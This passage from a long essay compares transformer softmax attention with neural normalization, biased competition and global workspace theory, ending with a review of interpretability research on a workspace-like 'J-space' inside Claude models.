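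Where normalization occurs in a system may also matter. For example, in earlier recordings from awake monkeys, the competition during flash suppression appeared mainly in areas beyond V1, where it accompanied a change in perception. In V1, only a moderate share of neurons changed their activity with what the monkey perceived, and the changes were small.

A neuron's neighbours also affect what normalization does. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from a face-selective and a body-selective region of the inferior temporal cortex. Normalization explained the responses to pairs of objects if each neuron's normalization pool consisted of neighbours that preferred the same category. Depending on the objects' categories, positions and contrasts, the neuron averaged the two, responded as though only one were present, or favoured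 the one on the side of space opposite the recorded hemisphere.

*Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* attributes part of the normalization pool's spatial extent to feedback from other cortical areas. In the theory from *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication*, a circuit normalizes its responses by adjusting how strongly it amplifies its own activity. Such circuits can also sustain activity for a long time, so the theory extends to working memory and decision-making.

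Normalization in a circuit that sustains its activity and sends it to many areas could contribute to access in a way that normalization in a photoreceptor cannot. The relevant evidence is therefore the circuit's connections and timing. A transformer would need comparable features, and using softmax doesn't show that it has them.

### An old circuit with a new use

Reynolds and Heeger gave a reason to think that normalization has a special connection with attention. They suggested that evolution "may have co-opted previously existing normalization circuits" in visual cortex to make attentional selection possible. These circuits would originally have kept responses within a useful range. The change could have been small, because boosting one input before an existing division is enough to weaken its competitors. Reynolds and Heeger offered no evolutionary evidence for the idea, such as a comparison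 of species with and without this kind of attention.

They also proposed that attention acts at every stage of the visual hierarchy and that its effects accumulate from one stage to the next. This could explain why attention usually changes responses more in later areas than in V1. Suppose two stimuli start out equal and attention multiplies the drive from one of them by only 1.2 at each of four stages. If each stage divides by the sum, with no constant, the attended stimulus's advantage grows as follows:

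| Stage | Advantage with exponent 1 | Advantage with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 to 1 | 12.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.1 to 1 | 237 to 1 |

With an exponent of 2, a weak bias becomes nearly complete selection after four stages. The calculation is too simple for real visual cortex, where later neurons have larger receptive fields and mix the two stimuli, but it shows that attentional effects can grow steeply along a hierarchy without any workspace. The larger receptive fields are another explanation for this growth, since more stimuli compete inside them.

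This growth doesn't favour the workspace reading, because a purely sensory hierarchy would show it too. A workspace theorist could still be right that the growth is useful because it delivers a clear winner to the areas that broadcast it.

Co-option is better evidence for a shared part than for a shared function. Feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm before birds used them to fly, and an ostrich has feathers but can't fly. In Reynolds and Heeger's account, the old part is the division and the new part is the attention field, which they assume is feedback from higher cortical areas. Softmax is a counterpart to the division, and a change in the query can act somewhat like the attention field, but the two together would still provide selection rather than broadcast.

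### Is attention the amplifier or the selector?

Separating the division from the bias also raises the question of which one should be called "attention". Most theories hold that attention's function is to select, but they disagree about why selection is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes theories that explain this need by the brain's limited processing capacity, others that explain it by limits on conscious thought, and a third group that doesn't appeal to capacity limits.

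The philosophers Fazekas and Nanay, in *Attention is Amplification, not Selection*, reject the shared assumption and argue that attention only amplifies some of the inputs to normalization, which does the selecting. Their main reason is that normalization selects even without attention. If one of two stimuli in a receptive field has much higher contrast, it dominates the response even when the animal attends elsewhere. Attention produces the same effect by strengthening a stimulus's signal in the brain without changing the stimulus.

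This explains how attention can raise a neuron's firing, lower it, or make its receptive field seem to shrink. Fazekas and Nanay argue that the amplification is the same in each case and that the effects differ because normalization responds to it differently. They are replying to some philosophers who had concluded that nothing at the neural level unites these effects.

One objection is that their definition is too broad, because the retina performs normalization and nobody would say that a retina attends. They answer that light adaptation includes no amplification beyond what the stimulus causes. They give a similar answer about glasses, which change the stimulation itself. They respond to the complaint that people attend and neurons don't by saying that amplification is only the core of a larger mechanism, all of which is required for attending.

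A flash that grabs attention seems to be a counterexample, because the stimulus does trigger the amplification. According to Fazekas and Nanay, the flash first wins the brain's ordinary sensory competition and draws attention, which then amplifies the signal further.

A harder objection is that attention amplifies some signals and not others, which sounds like selection. Fazekas and Nanay compare attention to a magnifying glass, which only magnifies while a person chooses where to hold it. In the Reynolds–Heeger model, the choice corresponds to where the attention field is high, and the magnification to how high it is. The dispute is partly about words, because one could equally well count the choice of target as part of attention. Wu holds in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* that selecting something for action is sufficient for attention. Fazekas and Nanay report that Wu has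 elsewhere identified attention with the output of divisive normalization.

Fazekas and Nanay's evidence for amplification without selection is weaker than it appears. In one experiment, people saw two striped patches, and an attended patch of 22 percent contrast looked the same as an unattended patch of 28 percent. But they also cite findings that attention reduces sensitivity at unattended locations, so the comparison alone can't show how much of the difference comes from strengthening the attended patch and how much from weakening the other.

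In V1 recordings by Sanayei and colleagues, models in which attention bypasses normalization best fit most of the neurons, which counts against the claim that one mechanism explains all the neural effects of attention. Amplifying the input to normalization may therefore be a common mechanism of attention but not a universal one.

On Fazekas and Nanay's view, a transformer's softmax would be the selective mechanism that attention acts on, not attention itself. Attention would be a change in the logits that the items themselves do not cause. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, a question raises one document's logit. This resembles the amplification that Fazekas and Nanay describe, but whether it counts is debatable because the question is also part of the model's input. On Wu's account, however, the softmax weights could be part of attention if they select information that guides an action.

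Softmax also cannot amplify items without selecting among them. Because it lacks the constant $\sigma$, a bias can change the weights only by favouring some items over others.

Neither answer would settle whether a transformer has access. Fazekas and Nanay report a near consensus that people can attend to something without being conscious of it, so a change in the logits could count as attention under their definition without making anything available for report.

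## Which workspace properties does softmax attention supply?

Workspace theorists also separate attention from conscious access. In the 2026 lecture *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene describes a pyramid of selection processes, of which only the last admits a content to the workspace. On this view, conscious access requires attention, but attention also operates on contents that never become conscious. Softmax attention might resemble the last step or an earlier one. To find out, we can test it for four properties: limited capacity, a winner shared by many systems, ignition and broadcast.

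### Limited capacity

The softmax weights for one query always add up to 1. This limits the total weight but not the number of items that share it. One way to count the items that effectively share it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if one item has all the weight and $n$ if $n$ items have equal weights. For "the cat slept" it is about 2. The fixed total weight therefore doesn't limit how many items can contribute.

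On Dehaene's account, a workspace admits one content at a time, and the next has to wait. People may not see a second stimulus at all if it appears briefly while the first still occupies the workspace, an effect called the attentional blink. When two items match a query equally well, softmax attention blends them with a weight of 0.5 each instead of making one wait.

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), which breaks workspace theory into six testable markers, adds that an overloaded workspace should admit some contents by priority and keep the others out, instead of degrading arbitrarily. Softmax attention doesn't do this, because extra competitors dilute the weight of the relevant item. Gollapudi and colleagues' limited pool comes closer, since only 256 documents could influence later attention. But they had to add that limit to softmax, and it still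 admits far more than one document.

A transformer also runs many of these competitions at once. In the original model, eight heads each compute a softmax for every position, so a source text of 1,000 tokens involves 8,000 competitions per layer and 48,000 across the six encoder layers. Each can have a different winner. Every layer passes on 512 numbers per token, so the amount it can carry grows with the length of the text, whereas a workspace's capacity doesn't grow when more objects come into view.

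Each head has a bottleneck, because it reduces everything it gathers for a position to 64 numbers. Desimone and Duncan described the same kind of scarcity, in which several objects compete for one receptive field. The head's limit applies separately at each position, whereas the workspace limit applies to the whole system.

### A common winner

Biased competition also includes an account of how separate competitions come to agree, which Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997) called the integrated competition hypothesis in *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*. Visual objects compete in many sensory and motor systems in the brain, and when one object gains in a system, others lose. An object that starts to win in one system tends to become dominant in the rest. The task can start this process by priming neurons in whichever system codes the relevant property, such as colour.

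The systems tend to settle on the same object, with one analysing its colour, another its shape and another how to reach for it. Duncan and colleagues identify this state with focused attention. They cite a model called SLAM to show how a win could spread. It has modules for colour, shape and location, and others for pairs of these properties. Suppose a person looks for something red in a display with a red O on the left and a green X on the right.

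1. Priming gives the red units an advantage over the green ones in the colour module.
2. The red units support the units for "red O" and "red on the left", which begin to beat those for "green X" and "green on the right".
3. These winners then support "O" in the shape module and "left" in the location module.

The red O ends up dominant in every module, although the task specified only its colour.

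Much of the evidence comes from extinction, in which a patient fails to notice an object on the affected side when another appears on the good side. If a disadvantage in one system spreads to the others, damage to any of many systems should cause extinction, and it does follow damage to a wide range of cortical and subcortical areas. For touch, even damage to the spinal cord or to nerves outside the brain sometimes causes it. Monkeys with V4 damage were severely impaired at discriminating features only when a distractor appeared in an unaffected part of the visual field.

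Some of this evidence supports competition better than it supports integration. Nerve damage weakens the signal to every later stage, so the signal could lose a single later competition even if competitions don't influence each other. Treatments for neglect are more informative about integration. Patients who neglect their left side can improve after moving the left hand in left space, wearing a patch over one eye, or receiving stimulation of the balance system. These treatments act directly on different systems, but all of them shift attention to the left. Similarly, healthy people find it easier to attend to a sound on the left when they turn their eyes, head or even trunk to that side.

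The hypothesis also explains why two properties are easier to judge when they belong to the same object. Once an object dominates every system, all its properties become available for action and report.

Integration across the senses has exceptions. An irrelevant sound can draw visual attention to its side, but an irrelevant visual stimulus doesn't draw auditory attention in the same way. Some patients neglect one side of space in one sense but not in another. Duncan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had established when integration is strong or weak.

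Integrated competition is the part of biased competition closest to a workspace. A single object dominates many systems at once, and the person can report it and act on it. Duncan and colleagues say this integration severely limits the brain's ability to work on different tasks in parallel. But their hypothesis has no central store, because the systems settle on the same object by supporting one another. Each system also works on its own aspect of the object, whereas a workspace makes the same content available to all systems.

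The softmaxes in a transformer layer have no comparable link, because each head computes its weights independently. Two heads that compare objects A and B can therefore favour different objects. For example, if the first head has a logit difference of 1 in favour of A, it gives A a weight of 0.73, and if the second has a difference of 0.5 in favour of B, it gives B a weight of 0.62.

A SLAM-like link would add support from each head to the other's logits. If $a$ and $b$ are the weights on A in the two heads, and $c$ is the strength of the link, then the logit differences in favour of A become

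$$\Delta_1 = 1 + c(2b - 1), \qquad \Delta_2 = -0.5 + c(2a - 1)$$

With $c$ = 2 and repeated updates, the weights on A settle at 0.87 and 0.73. Object A now wins in both heads, even though the second head's own evidence favours B.

A transformer could learn something similar across layers. The heads in one layer add their outputs to the same vectors that the next layer uses to compute its queries and keys, so an early winner can affect later competitions. But the architecture doesn't require the heads to agree, and disagreement is often useful because it lets them gather different information.

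Within a single head, one weight applies to the whole value vector, so an object's colour and shape stay together if the same vector holds both. But if different heads carry colour and shape, the colour could come from one object and the shape from another. People similarly mix up features when their attention is divided.

### Steep but continuous

With two competitors, softmax depends only on the difference between their logits, $\Delta = z_1 - z_2$:

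$$a_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is the logistic function, whose graph is an S-shaped curve.

| Logit difference | Weight on stronger item | Weight on weaker item | Increase in stronger item's weight if the difference grows by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

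The curve is steepest where the two logits are equal, and scaling up the logits makes it steeper. If the logits differ by 1, doubling them raises the larger weight from 0.73 to 0.88. But the curve has no jump at any finite scale, so a small enough change in the logits always produces a small change in the weights.

The operation also has no memory. If the difference rises from 0 to 5 and then falls to 1, the weight returns to 0.73, as if the difference had never been higher. Ignited activity, by contrast, sustains itself after the input that triggered it has weakened.

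Ignition and softmax attention can look more alike than they are because both involve a logistic curve. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) uses the logistic function for the probability that a stimulus of a given strength will trigger ignition. At the threshold, ignition occurs on half the trials, whereas a softmax weight of 0.5 produces an even blend on every run.

Noise can blur this distinction. Suppose the logit difference varies randomly across trials, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The weight then falls below 0.1 or above 0.9 on about two-thirds of trials, so the weights form two clusters without any self-sustaining activity. Two clusters in a network's responses are therefore not enough to show ignition. One would also have to show that the activity continues after its cause has ended.

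Rahbar looked for ignition across a network's layers rather than within softmax. He trained simple classifiers to detect linguistic properties at each layer and measured how abruptly their accuracy rose. The average steepness was 130 for standard transformers and 69 for Mamba, a design without attention. By Rahbar's formula, a steepness of 130 means that most of the rise happens within 0.03 of a layer. Measurements taken once per layer can't resolve such a short interval, so the exact values mean little. Steepness also didn't increase with input strength, although Rahbar had predicted from workspace theory that it would.

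### What recordings show about ignition

Dehaene contrasts ignition with an earlier, unconscious wave of activity that grows steadily with stimulus strength. Simulated networks of spiking neurons produce both, and feedback from higher areas amplifies the later activity. The softmax curve is smooth, so it looks more like the early wave.

Recordings from monkeys support part of this account. Bram van Vugt and colleagues (2018) trained monkeys to look at one place if they saw a faint stimulus and at another if they didn't. Reported stimuli evoked stronger activity in V1 and V4 than missed ones, followed by substantial late activity in the prefrontal cortex. Signals from missed stimuli tended to fade on the way from V1 through V4 to the prefrontal cortex. The late activity also appeared when a monkey reported a stimulus that wasn't there, so it followed the report more closely than the image.

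A larger study tested a different prediction about ignition. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate consortium's study of 256 people, which used fMRI, magnetic recordings and electrodes inside the skull. Supporters of workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, helped set the predictions in advance, and neutral teams ran the experiments.

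Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after each picture appeared. It also predicted a second burst when the picture vanished, because the blank screen would be a new conscious content. Between the bursts, according to the theory, the brain would hold the picture without sustained firing.

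Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas. An exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode that responded twice, though earlier than predicted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor sensitivity can't explain the absence of the predicted pattern in the prefrontal cortex, because the method could detect such responses.

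Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, but it carried no detectable information about which face or object a person was seeing, and little, if any, about which way a face was turned. Participants could see these details clearly, so the prefrontal cortex may not broadcast everything that people consciously see.

All the pictures were easy to see, so the study didn't test whether activity jumps at the boundary between seen and unseen. Its results do count against the claim that every change in conscious content triggers prefrontal ignition. The rival theory also failed a central prediction, and the consortium did not declare a winner. Softmax lacks ignition, which clearly distinguishes it from Dehaene's neuronal version of the theory, but one of that version's predictions about ignition has failed.

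### Repeating the operation

Softmax can acquire a threshold and a memory if its output becomes the next query. Suppose a network stores two patterns, +1 and −1, which serve as both keys and values. Its state $s$, a number between them, is the query, and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. The logits are $\beta s$ and $-\beta s$, so one round of attention gives

$$s_{\text{new}} = a_+ \cdot (+1) + a_- \cdot (-1) = \tanh(\beta s)$$

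where $a_+$ and $a_-$ are the softmax weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With $\beta$ = 2, a starting state of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at 0.96. A starting state of −0.1 settles at −0.96. Two nearly identical starts therefore end far apart, on opposite sides of a threshold at zero. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, both starts fade to zero.

Suppose the state has settled at 0.96 and a new input favours the other pattern by a logit difference of 1. A single softmax of that input alone would give the +1 pattern a weight of 0.27. The repeated softmax keeps that pattern's weight at 0.90, because the current state contributes to the next logits. If the new input is 20 percent stronger, the state switches to the other pattern. The repeated softmax's response therefore depends on its history, as ignition requires.

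Modern Hopfield networks, which are memory models with an attention-like update, can work this way. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that one update is usually enough to retrieve the right pattern when the stored patterns are far apart, so repeated updates matter most when the patterns are similar.

An ordinary transformer has no such loop, since it runs each layer only once per pass. Adding one would supply the threshold and the persistence but not broadcast, because a state can sustain itself without reaching any other process.

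### Broadcast

A workspace selects a content once and then makes it available everywhere, whereas softmax attention selects separately for each position. In "the cat slept", the attention output at "slept" goes only to that position. Other positions may also draw on "cat", but each does so through its own query, so for "cat" to reach a thousand later positions, a thousand queries must each give it some weight.

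Once the vector at "slept" includes part of the value of "cat", heads in later layers can carry that content to other positions, and the small network at each position can use it too. One piece of information may therefore reach many processes, which is a good part of what broadcast means.

The spread has two limits. In a model that generates text, the mask on later words stops information at "cat" from reaching the vector at "the". Information also moves only upward through the layers. In Dehaene's account, the workspace sends signals back to all the processors, including those that supplied its contents, but in a transformer the result of layer 20 can't reach layer 3 during the same pass.

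Information from a later layer can reach an earlier one through the text the model generates. Each generated token becomes part of the model's input, which every layer then processes. This loop includes a bottleneck, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. It also has a single winner, because the model must choose one token, but the model makes that choice from scores for the whole vocabulary, in a separate step from softmax attention. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, call the loop "a very shallow form of iteration", unlike processing in the brain, where several levels constrain one another at the same time.

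### How published assessments judge transformers

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived four indicators from workspace theory and applied them to transformers. The case that transformers meet these indicators relies on the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

| Indicator | Case that a transformer has it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
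| Specialized modules that work in parallel | Attention heads process information separately | It is unclear which parts count as modules |
| A workspace with limited capacity | The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the layers that write to it | It has as many dimensions as the input, so it may not be a bottleneck |
| Global broadcast | Later heads can use its contents at any position | Earlier layers receive nothing back |
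| Selection that depends on the current state | What a layer adds depends on what is already in the stream | No separate workspace queries the modules in turn |

Butlin and colleagues concluded that the case for transformers having any of the four workspace properties was relatively weak, mainly because they are not recurrent. They also observed that self-attention gives its inputs graded weights and has nothing like ignition. Perceiver, a related design that gathers inputs into a small shared space, came closer to having these properties. But that space does not generally send information back to the input modules, and only one output module uses its contents on a given run.

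*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers* is slightly more favorable, rating the basic GPT model as partly meeting the requirements for shared availability, parallel use and selection. It rates limited capacity as weak, and persistence and goal-driven selection as absent. Because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its models, the paper infers these ratings from the standard transformer design, and it marks the three partial ratings as low-confidence. When the system includes tools and a lasting memory, the ratings for persistence and goal-driven selection also rise to partial.

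Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that if workspace theory is correct, language agents might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. These agents combine a language model with components such as memory and planning. Their argument doesn't contradict Butlin and colleagues' verdict on transformers, because the added components can supply what softmax attention lacks.

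In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) accepts that standard language models don't seem to have a global workspace, but doubts that an AI system needs a limited-capacity workspace to be conscious. Without that requirement, the thousands of parallel competitions in a transformer would matter less, though the limits on broadcast would remain.

Chandaria and colleagues say that self-attention involves no genuine competition for a limited resource, whereas *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers* counts it as partial selection. Both are partly right. Items compete for weight, but only within one head at one position, and losing there doesn't exclude them from the rest of the network.

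Butlin and colleagues restated their indicator method in 2025. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions the method's assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and asks whether anyone could be in a position to judge a particular system conscious. These doubts don't affect the narrower question about workspaces, because a system could have a workspace whether or not it had experiences.

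Judgements based on architecture are limited because training can produce an organization that the architecture allows but doesn't require. Chandaria and colleagues qualified their negative conclusion for this reason, after researchers reported workspace-like representations inside Claude in 2026.

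## What does the workspace found in a language model say about attention?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported a small set of representations inside the model that behave in several ways like the contents of a global workspace. People can usually put into words what they are conscious of, so the team looked first for representations that Claude was in a position to put into words, rather than starting from attention. They then tested whether these had other workspace properties.

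Anthropic also invited three responses, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is Dehaene and Naccache's essay. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote another. Butlin and Long, who assessed transformers against workspace theory in 2023, wrote the third with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett.

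### The Jacobian lens

Suppose one nudges the residual stream slightly at some position in a middle layer. The nudge carries through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, at that position or later ones, and others less likely. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over a thousand samples of text:

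$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. A direction might promote the word "France" in one text for incidental reasons, but averaging over many texts keeps the directions that promote it in general.

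Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. These are the J-lens vectors. Applying the same two matrices to the model's current state gives a ranked list of the words it is disposed to produce, now or later. (The readout ends with a softmax over the vocabulary, but this is part of the measurement and has nothing to do with the softmax in attention heads.)

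For example, the middle-layer readout for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" includes "spider", although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Tokens outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors can make almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the states that a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can make with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of the residual stream never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance. Its readouts become meaningful about 38 percent of the way through the layers. After about 92 percent, they mostly show the next word of the output.

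### Swapping concepts

To test whether the J-space affects Claude's answers, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another. They measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector was present, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

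The "spider" vector might contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. Nanda found this persuasive and replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. On some of the Qwen prompts, though, the two swaps were about equally effective.

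In a stronger test, Gurnee and colleagues derived a representation of each concept without using the lens, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one task, the model named an item from a category, such as a sport, and a swap counted as successful if the new item entered the top five answers. In the other, the model answered questions with an intermediate step, and a swap counted as successful only if the new answer came first.

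| Task | Variance in the J-space part | Success with the J-space part | Success with the remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Intermediate step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column suggests that even the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

Another experiment tested broadcast by swapping one concept for another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, features an example in which exchanging "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across the full experiment, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Swaps failed more often with concepts that were only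 weakly present in the J-space already. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens misses.

### Tasks that don't need the J-space

Some uses of a concept don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

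Line lengths give a similar result. Claude can break lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space at 20 positions in the prompt. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65, but a similar replacement did not affect where Claude broke lines.

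Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. Summaries and translations became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, perhaps because the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

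Dehaene and Naccache compare this pattern to the division between conscious and automatic processing in people. They conclude that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability. This means that information selected for the J-space can be used flexibly elsewhere.

### How much fits

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. However, several vectors may stand for one idea. For example, after Claude read only the word "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

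Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present in the workspace at any point across all its layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words that had not yet appeared. If the list then switched from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may hold something closer to a single "state of mind" than dozens of separate contents.

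They had also suggested testing whether two mental tasks interfere, as they do in people. In an analysis added later, Claude copied a sentence while following instructions to concentrate on two other things. The table shows how often the second thing appeared in the readout at tokens where the first also appeared. For the comparison in the last column, Gurnee and colleagues measured the second task in a separate prompt.

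| What Claude held in mind | Second present with first | Expected without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and the answer to a sum | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts hardly interfered with each other, but a concept and a calculation mostly appeared at different tokens. The correct answer to the sum reached the top five words somewhere in the response on 72 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when the sum was the only extra task. Performance dropped, but by less than one would expect if the workspace could hold only one content at a time.

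### An all-or-none transition

Dehaene and Naccache's first draft objected that nobody had shown ignition in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment with ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A), the internal state in early layers moved smoothly from B to A. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it stayed close to B and then switched abruptly to A. Halfway through the layers, the J-space part had usually settled on one country even for the most ambiguous mixtures, while the rest of the state was often still between the two.

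This looks more like ignition than the smooth curve of a single softmax does. But the sharpening was spread over many layers, mostly between 21 and 42 percent of the way through the model, and it eventually affected the rest of the state too. Repeating a smooth operation can produce this result. In the earlier two-pattern example, five rounds of softmax attention turned a state of 0.1 into one close to 1. A transformer's layers could have a similar effect, although each has its own matrices.

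Two clusters of outcomes are not enough to show ignition, as in the earlier example with noisy logits. Dehaene and Naccache wanted to see the same stimulus produce different outcomes on different runs, but here the outcomes differed between sentences. If one sentence slightly favours Spain and another slightly favours Italy, a steep curve will produce two clusters even without ignition.

Both countries were at least partly present in every ambiguous input, so the experiment shows how the model selects one content over another, but not how a faint content enters the workspace. To test the latter, Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. They now say the new results point to a system with limited capacity, but that it's unclear whether its limits resemble people's.

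### Is it a global workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache see the lack of recurrence within a pass as a larger gap. They offer the succession of layers and the loop through generated text as partial substitutes. Gurnee and colleagues add that attention can retrieve earlier internal states directly, so Claude has less need to keep content active.

A preliminary experiment suggests that the J-space helps to connect events across a delay. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed adapting a conditioning test in which people need awareness to link two stimuli separated by a gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when many words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

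The brain's workspace is also thought to depend on particular neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its dimensions with everything else in the residual stream. Dehaene and Naccache regard this difference as an implementation detail that doesn't affect whether a machine could process information consciously.

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the term "global workspace" can run together:

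1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the system.
3. The stream connects specialized modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them, as workspace theory describes.

They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the second. For the third, nobody has shown that the rest of Claude consists of modules. They also point out that the method could exaggerate how unified the J-space is. The lens selects directions that affect later output, so its vectors should have unusually wide influence, even if each gets it in a different way.

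Butlin and colleagues still call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced. They remain highly uncertain whether the models have experiences, because having information available for reasoning and report may not be enough for experience.

Nanda is convinced that the model has a "working memory" for intermediate results, which is close to the first claim, but takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. A network that computes $(3 + 4) \times 2$ in one pass has to represent 7 somewhere, and using one direction for a concept is efficient when many later steps may need it. On this account, concepts don't have to compete for entry. Nanda is less sure of the finer details of the J-space's structure, including the evidence on attention heads and ambiguous input.

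### What puts content into the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space, but they found that the task matters. In one test, Claude read the same passage after one of two questions. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" or "adj" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. When it was asked what the next word would be, neither appeared, although Claude correctly answered with an adjective.

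Attention must have played some part in this, because nothing else could carry information from the question to the passage. But it may have done only that. The feedforward network at each position (the small network that follows attention in every layer) could then have computed the part of speech and written "adjective" into the residual stream.

Nanda gives an example of such a division of labour, based on earlier studies of how language models recall facts. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention first brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feedforward layers there look up facts about the person, such as "basketball" and "Chicago", before it is clear which will matter. Attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the phrase. In this case, attention selects among facts that the feedforward layers have already made available.

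The word lists are harder to explain by attention to the input alone. When Claude had read only the first few animals, the J-space already contained others that came later in the list. An attention head can't copy a word from a position the model hasn't reached, so these words must come from associations in the network's weights or from overlap between the J-lens vectors.

Measurements of the feedforward layers suggest that they read from and write to the J-space. In the workspace layers, a feedforward layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but the output directions of single neurons get no such boost. The neurons' connections for reading from the J-space are strongest in the early workspace layers, and their connections for writing to it are strongest in the late ones. These results come from the network's weights or from feeding a layer one direction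 at a time, so they show which effects the network is built to have, but not which ones occur when it processes a given text.

The evidence on attention heads concerns what they carry rather than how they choose it. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$$

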